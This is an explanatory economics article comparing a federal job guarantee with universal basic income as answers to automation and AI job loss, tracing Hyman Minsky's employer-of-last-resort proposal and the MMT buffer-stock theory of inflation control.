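# Job guarantee or universal basic income: two answers to job loss from automation

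## The two proposals and why AI has revived them

A job guarantee and a universal basic income are two ways for a government to support people when machines and software take over paid work. A job guarantee is a standing government offer of a paid job, with a set wage and benefits, to anyone able and willing to work. A universal basic income (usually just "basic income") is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, with no work requirement or means test. Both ideas are much older than artificial intelligence. Thomas Paine proposed in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that a national fund pay everyone fifteen pounds on turning 21, and the American economist Hyman Minsky argued from the 1960s that the government should hire anyone private employers do not. AI has brought both ideas back into politics because companies now sell software that does office work, and some of the people who build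 it expect it to do most other work too.

### What each one offers and asks

A job guarantee offers paid work to adults who want it, with no quota, so the number of jobs depends on how many people apply. *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government* (Pressley, 2024), a resolution that Massachusetts Democrat Ayanna Pressley introduced in the House of Representatives, proposes pay of at least $25 an hour, or about $52,000 for a full-time year. Workers would also receive health insurance like that of federal employees, paid sick days, family leave and retirement benefits. The work would include caring for children and old people, providing extra staff for schools and libraries, repairing streets and parks, disaster relief and public art. The federal government would fund the jobs, and local governments and community organisations would help choose the projects.

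A basic income is paid to every resident, including people with good jobs, without requiring anything in return. The agency that runs it has little to decide beyond who lives in the country and where to send the money. The definition doesn't set an amount. One proposal might pay $100 a month and another enough to live on, and their effects would be very different, so it helps to ask how much is being proposed when someone praises or attacks basic income.

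A worker who loses a $60,000 job in a country with a basic income of $1,000 a month is left with $12,000 a year, leaving aside unemployment insurance. Under a job guarantee on Pressley's terms, the same worker would earn $52,000 by taking the guaranteed job. A colleague who keeps a $60,000 job gains $12,000 from the basic income, before whatever tax pays for it, and nothing directly from the guarantee. At these levels, the guarantee gives a lot to the relatively few people who take the jobs, while the basic income gives a modest sum to everybody.

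### Near relatives

People often confuse a job guarantee with workfare, which requires welfare claimants to do assigned tasks or lose their payments. Someone who refuses a guaranteed job loses only the wage. Pressley's 2024 text preserves this difference by keeping every existing safety-net programme, including unemployment insurance, alongside the jobs. If a legislature cut benefits for anyone who turned down a guaranteed job, it would turn the job guarantee into workfare.

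Ordinary public works also differ from a job guarantee in that they hire only as many people as a project needs or the budget allows. A government that wants a bridge hires the workers to build it, often through contractors and often with particular skills, and lets them go when it is finished. Even the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that hired unemployed people directly in the 1930s, never had enough money to hire everyone who qualified. A guarantee starts with the applicants and then has to find useful work for them, which is harder.

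The closest relative of a basic income is the negative income tax, which Milton Friedman popularised in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). The government pays a sum *G* to people with no earnings and withdraws it at a rate *t* as earnings *E* rise, so the payment is *G* − *tE* until it reaches zero. With *G* at $12,000 and *t* at 50%, someone with no earnings receives $12,000, someone earning $10,000 receives $7,000 and has $17,000 in total, and the payment runs out at earnings of $24,000. Under a basic income of $12,000 funded by a 50% tax on all earnings, the person earning $10,000 receives $12,000, pays $5,000 in tax and also ends up with $17,000. If the negative income tax scheme also taxes earnings above $24,000 at 50%, the two schemes leave everyone with the same income.

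A basic income and a negative income tax differ in the timing and size of their flows. A basic income arrives regardless of what the tax office knows about a person's earnings, while a negative income tax adjusts to a job loss only once the tax office learns of it. The basic income also looks far more expensive in a budget, because the government pays out much of the money and then collects it back in taxes.

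"Guaranteed income" is a looser term for a cash floor that goes only to some people or shrinks as they earn more. Most trials that newspapers call tests of basic income are of this kind. They give money to a few hundred or a few thousand people, usually poor, for a year or several. Researchers can learn a good deal from them about how those people spend their time, but very little about rents, wages or taxes in a country where everyone gets the payment.

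### Temporary and lasting job loss

Technological unemployment, a term John Maynard Keynes made famous in 1930, is joblessness that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Suppose software lets an accounting firm serve its clients with six people instead of ten. The other four start looking for work. Meanwhile the service gets cheaper, clients buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, and other employers hire. How long the four are out of work depends on where those new jobs are and what skills the jobs require.

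The unemployment rate can stay the same even as the labour market gets worse for people trying to get in. Let *s* be the share of employed people who lose or leave a job each month and *f* the share of unemployed people who find one. If both stay constant, and no one enters or leaves the workforce, the unemployment rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*). With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, it is 3.8%. If AI raises *s* to 1.5%, the rate rises to 5.7%. But if employers both fire less and hire less, so that *s* falls to 0.8% and *f* to 20%, the rate is still 3.8%, while the average spell of unemployment lengthens from four months to five.

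All of that assumes that enough new work eventually turns up. For the demand for labour to fall permanently, machines would have to become cheaper than people at nearly everything, including the new tasks that growth creates, so that the money saved on accountants paid for more machine work. Faster retraining would not help much in that case. The damage might not appear as unemployment, because wages could drop until employers found people worth hiring again, or people could stop looking for work. The official American unemployment count includes only people who are available for work and either have looked for it in the past four weeks or are on temporary layoff.

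Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, makes the same distinction in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*. Sperling finds growing agreement that AI could dislocate millions of workers, and treats the marginalisation of human work as a further, much less certain possibility. Forecasts mostly describe the dislocation. In *Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that some 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to move to new ones. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. In an interview for Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*,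 the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards also doubts that AI will create a permanently idle class, but still wants the government to repair the safety net. On these views, the problem is the move from old jobs to new ones, which can be long and expensive enough to justify a large programme by itself.

### What the late-2026 data show

American unemployment is low. It was 4.4% in December 2025 according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026, and fell to 4.0% in November. But Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year, and that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%.

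Economists read those figures in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics saw an economy at or near full employment that had run short of people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw a "low hire, low fire" market, which is the case in the arithmetic above where the rate stays the same and newcomers wait longer. One month's figures cannot settle the question. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that a change in payrolls must be about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change. According to the same release, 7.1 million people were unemployed in October, another 6.0 million were outside the labour force but wanted a job, and 4.8 million were working part time because they could not get full-time hours. The headline rate therefore leaves out many of the people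 a job guarantee might draw in.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a new non-profit for retraining workers backed by two dozen companies and philanthropies (Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026), looked directly for AI's effect on the job market. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth path of white-collar employment to the present and compared it with the actual count. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs against an expected 33.4 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or between 4% and 5%. White-collar employment has dropped by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the shortfall consists of workers who were never hired.

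The researchers themselves point to causes other than AI, namely higher interest rates and firms reversing their heavy pandemic hiring. The timing fits this explanation for at least the early part of the gap, since ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023 and few offices could have replaced anyone with it. The size of the gap also depends on the trend line the researchers drew, because a shrinking labour force would leave employment below an old trend with or without AI. Professional and business services, the biggest office-based sector, is growing again and has added 269,000 jobs since October 2025.

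The better evidence for an AI effect concerns beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021–2026, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. Interest rates may explain part of this gap, since technology and finance use a lot of AI and also respond strongly to rates. Still, the gap fits what some employers say they could do with AI. Jason Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what some 35 did at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Furman ran it, and worries about the young economists who learn by doing that work. Furman sees difficulty in "certain pockets of the labor market", and the evidence supports little more than that. AI is probably slowing the hiring of beginners in some offices,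 but a general fall in the demand for labour is not visible yet. Such a fall would reduce real pay, which has dropped, but inflation alone can also cause that.

### Who backs what

The best-known advocates of universal payments run companies that build AI. In the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed taxing large companies each year at 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares, taxing private land at the same rate, and distributing the proceeds to every adult citizen. He estimated that this could pay each adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. In 2024 he suggested giving everyone a share of computing capacity instead. Elon Musk has spoken since about 2023 of a "universal high income", and told an audience in Paris in May 2024 that probably none of us would have a job and that there would be no shortage of goods or services. He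 specified neither an amount nor a tax to fund it. Altman's fund might work in an economy that still had plenty of jobs, whereas Musk's income assumes that machines have already made nearly everything cheap.

Ayanna Pressley reintroduced the job guarantee resolution on 17 September 2026. *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (Ayanna Pressley's office, 2026) describes an enforceable legal right to a job for all adults seeking one, with federal money and local delivery. Its case rests on the civil rights movement, discrimination in hiring and the need to keep people spending in recessions. Its claim that unemployment was "surging" does not match the national rate, which was 4.1% in August, though the rate for Black workers, Pressley's main concern, rose from 6.0% in August to 7.0% in September, while the rate for white workers went from 3.7%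 to 3.6%. The connection with AI comes largely from others, such as *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (Main Street Independent, 2026). The resolution's 2024 text mentioned automation in one of its many preambles.

The resolution is not binding and would not create any jobs if it passed. Its 2024 version expresses the "sense of the House" that the government has a duty to set up a job guarantee. That version went to the House Committee on Education and the Workforce in February 2024, the last action that LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records for it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, has tied public jobs to AI much more closely. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, a May 2026 op-ed in The American Prospect, he warns of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression, when the rate reached 24.9%, and calls for a mass employment programme funded by a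 tax on AI.

Gene Sperling's *On AI* (2026) makes the fullest recent case against universal payments from within the Democratic mainstream. It groups basic income with newer plans for an "AI dividend", under which a public fund would hold shares in AI companies and pay out cash, and for "universal basic capital", which would hand out the shares themselves. Sperling agrees that the public should share in very large AI profits, but argues that equal payments to everyone undervalue work as a source of dignity and connection, ignore how a tight job market raises wages, use up money that could create jobs, and miss the chance to employ people in care, education and other areas of unmet need. According to Irwin and Brown, Sperling would fund the new jobs from the gains from AI. This is close to a job guarantee but is a weaker commitment, since a government can aim for full employment and fund many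 jobs without owing one to any particular applicant.

### Where the proposals divide

The proposals divide on prices, cost, employers' power and the worth of work itself.

The dispute over prices is the most technical of these. Someone in a guaranteed job produces something as well as spending a wage. Economists of Modern Monetary Theory, which holds that a government issuing its own currency is limited by inflation and real resources rather than revenue, argue that a fixed wage for such jobs would help keep prices steady. Critics expect a wage of $25 an hour to draw workers away from private firms, which would then raise pay to keep them and raise prices to cover it. A basic income adds spending without adding output, so its effect on prices depends heavily on the taxes that come with it and on whether AI has made goods plentiful.

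Whether a job guarantee or a basic income costs more depends on whether one counts per person or in total. Franklin Roosevelt's aides advised in the 1930s that cheques would be considerably cheaper than jobs, because jobs came with the costs of housing, transport, food and supervision. That is true for a given group of unemployed people, but a basic income also goes to everyone who is not unemployed, and Sperling worries that it would leave no money for anything else.

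Both proposals would weaken employers' power over workers by improving their outside option, which is what they can fall back on if they leave or refuse a job. Pressley's office expects the guarantee to push low-wage employers to improve pay and benefits, since anyone could leave for a public job. A basic income large enough to live on would let people refuse bad work without taking another job, but a small one might strengthen employers' power by making low wages easier to live on.

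Roosevelt chose jobs despite their cost, to preserve what he called people's "self-respect, their self-reliance and courage and determination". Sperling takes the same view today and would count much of the care that people now give unpaid as work. Supporters of a basic income can agree with nearly all of this and still object to the remedy, because people who nurse a parent or bring up children are already working, and cash would let them continue without first turning that care into a government job.

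## Minsky's case for government as employer of last resort

### The automation debate of the 1960s

Americans argued over jobs and cash as answers to automation in the 1960s, when companies were installing their first computers and unemployment had been high for years. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers, trade unionists and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. The committee warned that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, would give the country almost unlimited capacity to produce while needing less and less labour. Most people could buy things only if they earned wages, so displaced workers would stay poor in a country able to supply everybody. The committee wanted the government to replace unemployment insurance and welfare with an adequate income guaranteed to every individual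 and family "as a matter of right". It left open whether everyone would receive a payment or only people whose incomes fell short.

As evidence, the committee pointed out that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1961, well above the post-war average, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% and stood at about 30% among Black teenagers. But the country had just come through a recession, and firms recovering from one often produce more with their remaining staff before they hire again. The committee also wanted at least $2 billion a year of public works, but only to ease the transition, and it thought presenting such spending as a route to full employment was "deceptive". Two signers, the economist Robert Theobald and the car worker James Boggs, objected even to this spending because they expected machines to fill the new jobs too.

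The White House replied that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on technological change. That August, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included the economist Robert Solow and the car workers' leader Walter Reuther. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, joined later and dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because his company sold them. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work" and blamed the high unemployment on weak spending. If output per hour grows by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while working hours shrink by 0.3% or 0.4%, output has to grow by a little over 4% a year just to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by 2.4% a year, too slowly even for the slower labour force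 growth of those years. After the government cut taxes in 1964, unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4%.

Daniel Bell, a sociologist on the commission, later wrote that the cybernetic revolution had "quickly proved to be illusory" (quoted in Akarinohon's *The Triple Revolution*). The economics blog Conversable Economist (2014) agrees that the commission was right about the 1960s but calls it controversial whether technology will continue to spare jobs. The fall in unemployment is strong evidence about that decade, but it doesn't establish what more capable machines would do.

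The commission wanted both jobs and cash, for different people. It expected higher total spending to provide jobs for workers with reasonably attractive skills. For people at the back of the hiring queue, it proposed public service jobs at no less than the federal minimum wage, and it described the government's role as that of "an employer of last resort". The program would start with about 500,000 jobs for $2 billion, and the commission estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other services could use 5.3 million such workers. It called employing the unemployed "almost costless" in one sense, since they already consume and would now also produce. For people who could not or should not work, it recommended an income floor and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, which would cost from $2 billion to over $20 billion a year.

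### Why training and growth miss the poorest

The term "employer of last resort" is Hyman Minsky's. He taught at Berkeley in the early 1960s and later became famous for a theory of financial crises. He wanted a job programme similar to the commission's but far larger, and he wanted it to be the centre of economic policy rather than a remedy for the people other policies had missed.

Minsky set out much of the case in "The Role of Employment Policy", a paper he gave at a Berkeley conference in 1965. Johnson's War on Poverty relied heavily on training and welfare. In a passage that Stephens reprints in *Minsky on the War on Poverty*, Minsky complained that it meant to end poverty "by changing people, rather than the economy" and could only "spread poverty more fairly". If 100 people want work and employers offer 95 jobs, training the five who miss out may get them hired, but then five others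 will miss out.

*Minsky's Approach to Employment Policy and Poverty* (Wray, 2007) collects Minsky's further objections to training from his published and unpublished papers. (L. Randall Wray studied under Minsky and became a leading economist of Modern Monetary Theory, or MMT.) It takes 18 years or more to bring up and educate a worker, and people are poor now. The economy also keeps making particular skills obsolete, so retraining never catches up. Minsky also thought it unjust to tell poor people they must change before they may work. The case against training is weaker when employers have vacancies they cannot fill, because a retrained worker then takes a job nobody else was getting. Minsky accepted that shortages of skilled workers and unemployment occur together, but expected a large pool of people with the wrong skills to remain.

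Minsky found a different fault in general stimulus, meaning tax cuts or extra spending to raise demand across the economy. He argued that the money reaches the leading industries first, where unions and large firms can raise wages and prices while unemployment elsewhere is still high. Fearing inflation, the government then slows the economy, and the low-paid, whose wages rise last, lose their gains. Minsky's *Effects of Shifts of Aggregate Demand upon Income Distribution* (1968) gives one reason their wages rise late. As long as people keep leaving the countryside for work, low-wage industries can hire them for a fixed margin above rural incomes.

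According to Minsky, wages became more unequal between 1948 and 1966 even though the economy grew quickly. But he also reported in his 1968 paper that the spread of hourly earnings narrowed slightly after 1960, as unemployment fell. This supports his belief that the low-paid gain most when workers are scarce, but it also suggests that ordinary stimulus helped them more than he gave it credit for. He wanted what he called tight full employment, when employers in most occupations and places would hire more people at current wages if they could find them, and he doubted that stimulus alone could sustain this.

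### Investment, profits and debt

Minsky's other complaint about stimulus came from his work on finance. Governments usually try to raise employment by encouraging businesses to invest, and he thought this made financial crises more likely.

His reasoning starts from where profits come from. Suppose workers spend all their wages and owners save all their profits, and ignore foreign trade. Total spending is wages *W* plus investment *I* plus government spending *G*. All of it becomes someone's income, as after-tax wages *W*, after-tax profits *P* or taxes *T*. So *W* + *I* + *G* = *W* + *P* + *T*, and therefore

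*P* = *I* + (*G* − *T*).

Total profits equal investment plus the government's deficit. The Levy Economics Institute, where Minsky spent his last years, treats this relation as central to his theory. A firm that borrows to build a factory adds to other firms' profits. In an expansion, those profits make earlier loans look safe, so banks lend more and firms borrow more. Minsky called a firm's finance "hedge" if its income covers both interest and repayments, "speculative" if its income covers only the interest, and "Ponzi" if it must borrow even to pay interest. During long expansions, firms move away from hedge finance. When investment then slows, profits fall across the economy and firms that relied on new loans cannot pay their debts.

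A government that relies on private investment for full employment is therefore relying on private debt to fund jobs. Public jobs need no private borrowing. When firms lay people off, more people take public jobs and tax revenue drops, so the deficit *G* − *T* widens as *I* shrinks, which holds profits up. Minsky did not think public employment would end financial crises, because he believed that any floor under the economy makes lenders and firms bolder. Wray attributes part of the post-war growth in risky debt to this effect of defence and welfare spending.

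A business hires a worker if it expects to sell what they produce for more than they cost. Businesses therefore hire least when the most people need work, and may never hire someone they expect to produce little. In *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy* (1986), Minsky argued that only a government can offer jobs whether or not they are profitable. It can offer to hire everyone who applies at one fixed wage, which economists call an infinitely elastic demand for labour. The government would be the employer of last resort, as a central bank is the lender of last resort, lending to sound banks when nobody else will. Minsky also noted that without such an offer the true minimum wage is zero, because that is what someone without a job earns, whereas with it the programme's wage would become the real minimum.

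Private employers learn from profit whether anyone wants the work, and a programme that gives up the profit test loses that information. Minsky's answer was to make the results visible, so that taxpayers would judge the programme by its parks, streets and child care.

### His objections to cash

The rival proposal in Minsky's day was the negative income tax, and in a 1969 paper he examined its effects on the whole economy. He expected it to raise prices. Some people, particularly married women, would work less, so employers would have to pay more. A guaranteed income would also act like free insurance, so people would feel richer, spend more and hold less money in reserve against bad times. Prices would rise until the payment bought less than Congress had intended, and increasing the payment would push prices up again.

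The spending half of this argument depends on taxes, as it does for a basic income. Wages from public jobs also add to spending, and the jobs' output may do little to hold prices down, since people spend most of their wages on food and rent while the programme would produce services such as clean streets. MacroScan's *Basic Income Grants* likens the negative income tax to a basic income, and Minsky's points about insurance and spending apply to a basic income too. His political objection applies less well. He thought taxpayers would turn against payments to the poor because they expect something back for their money and regard earned income as deserved. Wray takes the American reaction against welfare under Presidents Reagan and Clinton as proof. But taxpayers would also receive a basic income, and they might well defend it.

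Writers on the American left have argued over whether Minsky opposed cash benefits on principle. People's Policy Project's *Hyman Minsky's Views on the Welfare Mess* (2018) quotes a 1975 paper in which he attacked the "wrongheadedness" of resorting to "the dole", by which he meant cash or services "where nothing is required in exchange". The journalist Zach Carter replied that Minsky's concern was inflation, which was eroding the value of people's benefits. People's Policy Project, a think tank, rejected this reading in *Hyman Minsky Really Did Oppose the Dole on Principle* (2018).

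The think tank has the stronger argument. Wray, an admirer, also reports that Minsky expected welfare to create a dependent class that would damage social cohesion, and that he believed jobs affirm the dignity of labour. Neither point concerns prices. But the principle applied only to adults able to work. Minsky wanted welfare for people who could not or should not work, and he favoured an allowance for every child and medical care for everyone.

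### The jobs and what they would cost

Minsky modelled his proposal on three New Deal programmes: the Works Progress Administration; the Civilian Conservation Corps, which sent young men to work on forests and parks; and the National Youth Administration, which gave students and other young people part-time jobs. *The Social and Economic Importance of Full Employment* credits such programmes with buildings, dams, trails and even music that Americans still enjoy. The Works Progress Administration mostly took people whom local relief offices had certified as needy, usually one per family, but Minsky wanted no means test or educational requirement.

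*What Jobs Should a Public Job Guarantee Provide?*, a survey of Minsky's writings, reports that he wanted the work to be useful to the whole of society, located where people need jobs, and suited to applicants as they are. The public sector would organise it project by project and pay a minimum wage, and government agencies would bid for workers by proposing projects. Minsky also allowed for part-time jobs and a lower wage for young people. By 1973 he had conceded that some services, such as child care centres, would need permanent staff even when private employers were hiring, because towns would come to rely on them.

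Minsky's calculations deal more with the programme's effects than with its cost. In the mid-1960s, 30% of the poor worked part time and 40% did not work at all, and he estimated that a minimum-wage job for every household could remove perhaps two-thirds of poverty. That estimate may be too high, because the commission found that about half the people in poverty in 1963 lived in households whose breadwinner already worked full time. A guaranteed job would help those households only if it paid better than the breadwinner's existing job or gave them a second earner.

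Minsky also used the economist Arthur Okun's rule of thumb that each percentage point off the unemployment rate adds about 3% to national output. He calculated that cutting unemployment to 2.5% would add three to five times the output needed to lift every household out of poverty. The range depends on the starting unemployment rate. Output was then about $700 billion a year, and Johnson's economic advisers had put the shortfall in poor families' incomes at about $11 billion. Starting from 5% unemployment, the cut would add about $52 billion, nearly five times the shortfall. Starting from 4%, the administration's eventual target, it would add about $31 billion, nearly three times the shortfall. But Okun's rule describes recoveries in which private firms lengthen hours and restart idle machines, so a person hired at the minimum wage to clear a park would add much less. The extra output also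 would not automatically go to the poor.

In 1973, Minsky proposed that taxes should cover all government spending when 4.5% of the labour force held guaranteed jobs. The government would run a deficit when more people needed the jobs and could run a surplus when fewer did. At the time, 4.5% of the labour force was about four million people. Paying them all full time at the minimum wage of $1.60 an hour would have cost about $13 billion, or roughly 1% of national output, excluding materials and supervision. The same share of today's labour force would be between seven and eight million people, slightly more than the number officially unemployed in October 2026.

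### What he said about automation

Minsky was writing while Americans were debating cybernation, yet automation plays only a small part in his employment papers. In the writings Wray surveys, he comes closest to the subject when he discusses obsolete skills. He thought a changing economy would always put some people out of work, and that skilled workers who lost good jobs and fell back on the programme would need retraining to leave it. He also borrowed the economist William Baumol's argument that industries with fast productivity growth need fewer and fewer workers, so more of the workforce ends up in industries where productivity barely rises. This is a prediction about where people will work, and it assumes there will be work for them.

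Minsky therefore sides with the commission against the memorandum. In his theory, mass unemployment comes from weak spending and unstable finance, and his remedy assumes private firms will want most of the workers back. His case fits temporary displacement well. An accountant who loses a job to software could take public work at once, without first qualifying for a training course.

Minsky's proposal fits a lasting fall in the demand for labour much less well. In a 2009 book that EconoSpeak's *Job Guarantee versus Work Time Regulation* (2018) excerpts at length, Robert LaJeunesse argues that a government that kept full employment this way would have to retain most of the unemployed on public projects permanently. He would rather shorten everyone's working hours and share out the remaining jobs. Minsky's budget rule would also need rewriting, since a pool that stayed at 15% of the labour force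 would mean a permanent deficit unless taxes rose. His argument from fairness, that people deserve the chance to work as they are, would still hold, but the economic argument would depend on whether the public work was worth having.

### Minsky and today's advocates

Today's job guarantee comes directly from Minsky's proposal. Wray says that by the early 1970s Minsky had made virtually every argument recently offered for such a programme. In the 1990s and 2000s economists at the Levy Institute and the University of Missouri–Kansas City, including Wray, developed his proposal further, and Argentina drew on their version for the emergency jobs programme it started in 2002. Pavlina Tcherneva of the Levy Institute, a leading academic advocate of the guarantee, came to the subject through Minsky's idea.

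His views on public finance fit MMT less well. Bill Mitchell, an Australian economist who helped to develop MMT, thinks that Minsky came to worry about deficits and that none of his later positions are consistent with the school. The 1973 rule supports Mitchell's view, since MMT rejects balancing the budget as an aim in itself. However, Minsky argued in 1965 that the fixed exchange rates of the time hindered continuous full employment, which MMT economists also believe. Wray, rather than Minsky, concluded that a government with a floating currency need not worry about affording the jobs. A country could adopt Minsky's programme without accepting that conclusion, by raising taxes.

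Minsky's programme would have paid less than current proposals. He wanted it to pay the minimum wage, well below Pressley's $25 an hour plus benefits. The 1968 federal minimum of $1.60 would be about $15 in today's money, so the gap is smaller than a comparison with the $7.25 that Congress set for 2009 suggests. Minsky also wanted to change what private employers paid, but gradually, by having the programme's wage rise faster than high wages for years.

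In other respects Minsky asked for more than his successors do. EconoSpeak notes that in 1968 he paired public jobs with restraints on profits and investment, and in 1987 he supported a 32-hour week of minimum-wage work alongside a children's allowance. Wray adds that Minsky also wanted limits on pay rises for well-paid workers and price controls on what the government buys, including weapons and health care. Minsky thought some of these restraints were needed to stop higher pay at the bottom from causing inflation. Pressley's resolution sets a much higher wage and has no comparable way to restrain prices.

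Tcherneva (2026), in *After the Wreckage*, moves beyond the original design. She argues that the picture of a pool of workers that grows in recessions and shrinks in booms "was useful but is no longer sufficient", because it does nothing about irregular hours, missing benefits or wage theft in existing jobs. She wants the guarantee to set a standard that private employers must match and to help rebuild public services after years of cuts. She therefore no longer advises keeping the programme as small as possible, or sees a need for a clear line between guaranteed jobs and ordinary public ones. Minsky had allowed for permanent staff, but only as an exception in a programme that private employers would empty in good times. If guaranteed jobs become as good as ordinary public jobs, fewer people will leave them when private hiring recovers, and the programme will steady the economy less than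 he intended.

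## How a fixed-wage job guarantee is meant to control inflation

Most economists expect inflation to speed up when unemployment gets very low, because workers can ask for higher pay and employers have few other people to hire. A job guarantee would remove most unemployment, so its supporters need another way to hold down wages and prices. MMT economists propose fixing the wage for guaranteed jobs and letting the number of jobs vary. Warren Mosler, an American fund manager, and Bill Mitchell reached this idea separately in the 1990s, and Randall Wray developed it with them.

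### Taxes, money and unemployment

MMT economists start with taxes. The US government requires them to be paid in dollars, and only the government and its central bank, the Federal Reserve, can issue the money that finally settles them. Everyone who owes tax therefore has to sell something for dollars, and most people sell their work. Mosler's *Full Employment AND Price Stability* gives the example of colonial Africa, where governments required taxes on houses, cattle and people to be paid in money so that Africans would grow cash crops or work on European farms and in mines.

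On this view, the government spends by crediting bank accounts and doesn't have to collect the revenue first. Taxes later cancel part of that money. They also make people want the currency and limit how much they can buy, which keeps spending from exceeding what the economy can produce. The Levy Economics Institute's *Whatever It Takes* (2026) concludes that government spending should "balance the economy at full employment, not balance the budget".

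Unemployment appears when people want to earn more dollars than the government has supplied. Suppose the government spends $100 and demands $100 in tax, while people also want to save $10. They need to earn $110, so $10 worth of the work they offer goes unsold. Borrowing from one another doesn't help, because one person's saving is then another's debt. The government could close the gap by spending $110 or by taxing only $90. Wage cuts would close it only if they made people want to save less. Wray (1997), in *Government as Employer of Last Resort*, infers from involuntary unemployment that the deficit is too small.

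The accounting is sound and much older than MMT, but that inference is doubtful. Malcolm Sawyer, an economist at the University of Leeds, gives the example of a town whose main employer has closed (*Employer of last resort*, 2003). The town may lack the equipment to employ everyone, and its people may have skills that no other local firm uses. A larger deficit would raise spending without supplying the missing equipment or matching skills. Palley (2019), in *What's Wrong With Modern Money Theory (MMT)*, adds that government spending is not the only source of money for taxes, since a central bank can also create it by lending to banks or buying bonds. But Palley regards the job guarantee as separable from MMT, so someone could reject MMT's theory of money and still think a fixed-wage guarantee would steady prices.

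### A fixed wage in place of a fixed budget

Mosler compares the government to a monopolist because it alone issues the currency. A monopolist can set a price and let buyers decide the quantity, or set a quantity and accept whatever price results. Governments now budget a quantity of money and buy at market prices. If they spend too much, prices rise, so they hold spending down and leave some people unemployed. Under the gold standard, governments set a price for gold and bought whatever people brought them. A job guarantee would similarly set a wage for basic labour and hire anyone willing to work for it. In *Fiscal Policy and the Job Guarantee*, Mitchell and Mosler (2002) call this spending on a price rule instead of a quantity rule.

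The mechanism has five steps:

1. The government sets a base wage at or near the legal minimum and hires anyone who asks for a job at that wage.
2. In a slump, people who lose private jobs move into guaranteed ones. Public spending rises without any new law.
3. In a boom, private employers hire from the pool by paying a little more, or "at some spread" to the base wage, as Mosler puts it. The government doesn't raise its wage to keep anyone.
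4. The pool shrinks, and so does the public spending on it.
5. If inflation still rises, the government raises taxes or cuts other spending, or the central bank raises interest rates. Some people lose ordinary jobs and join the pool.

Much of the inflation control comes from the government restraining demand. Mitchell (1998), in *The Buffer Stock Employment Model and the NAIRU*, acknowledges that the guarantee therefore controls inflation "in much the same way as monetarism". Mosler told Mitchell that ordinary inflation could follow if the pool of guaranteed workers shrank and the government did nothing. The fixed wage gives employers an alternative to bidding for each other's staff, but it can't hold down all other wages by itself.

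Standard theory has a similar threshold, the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), which is the unemployment rate below which inflation keeps rising. Mitchell replaces it with a measure of the pool. If *J* people hold guaranteed jobs and *E* people hold all other jobs, the buffer employment ratio is *J*/(*J* + *E*). The NAIBER (non-accelerating inflation buffer employment ratio) is the value of this ratio at which inflation stays steady. Watts and Mitchell (2026), in *The Sustainability of Full Employment under a Job Guarantee*, note that the two thresholds have different denominators, because the NAIRU is a share of the labour force, which includes people without jobs. The difference is small. If 93 of 100 workers have ordinary jobs, five have guaranteed jobs and two are between jobs, the guaranteed workers are 5% of the labour force and 5.1% of total employment.

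Watts and Mitchell also dismiss the NAIRU as useless for policy because estimates of it are so imprecise. The NAIBER is even less certain, because no country has run a fixed-wage guarantee open to everyone and nobody has measured a NAIBER. In *Answers from the MMTers* (Naked Capitalism, 2018), MMT economists report that their own study, using conventional modelling techniques, found that a guarantee would moderate inflation, but this forecast comes from a model built on an economy without a guarantee.

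### One hundred workers in a boom and a slump

In a simple example, 100 people all want to work. Ordinary jobs pay $1,000 a week on average, unemployment benefit is $300, and the guarantee's base wage is $600, or $15 an hour for 40 hours. In normal times there are 95 ordinary jobs. For simplicity, the example leaves out the cost of materials and supervisors and has the number of ordinary jobs change in the same way with or without the guarantee.

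| | Normal times | Slump | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jobs | 95 | 90 | 98 |
| People left over | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Weekly public spending on them: benefits | $1,500 | $3,000 | $600 |
| Weekly public spending on them: guaranteed jobs | $3,000 | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| Total weekly income: benefits | $96,500 | $93,000 | $98,600 |
| Total weekly income: guaranteed jobs | $98,000 | $96,000 | $99,200 |

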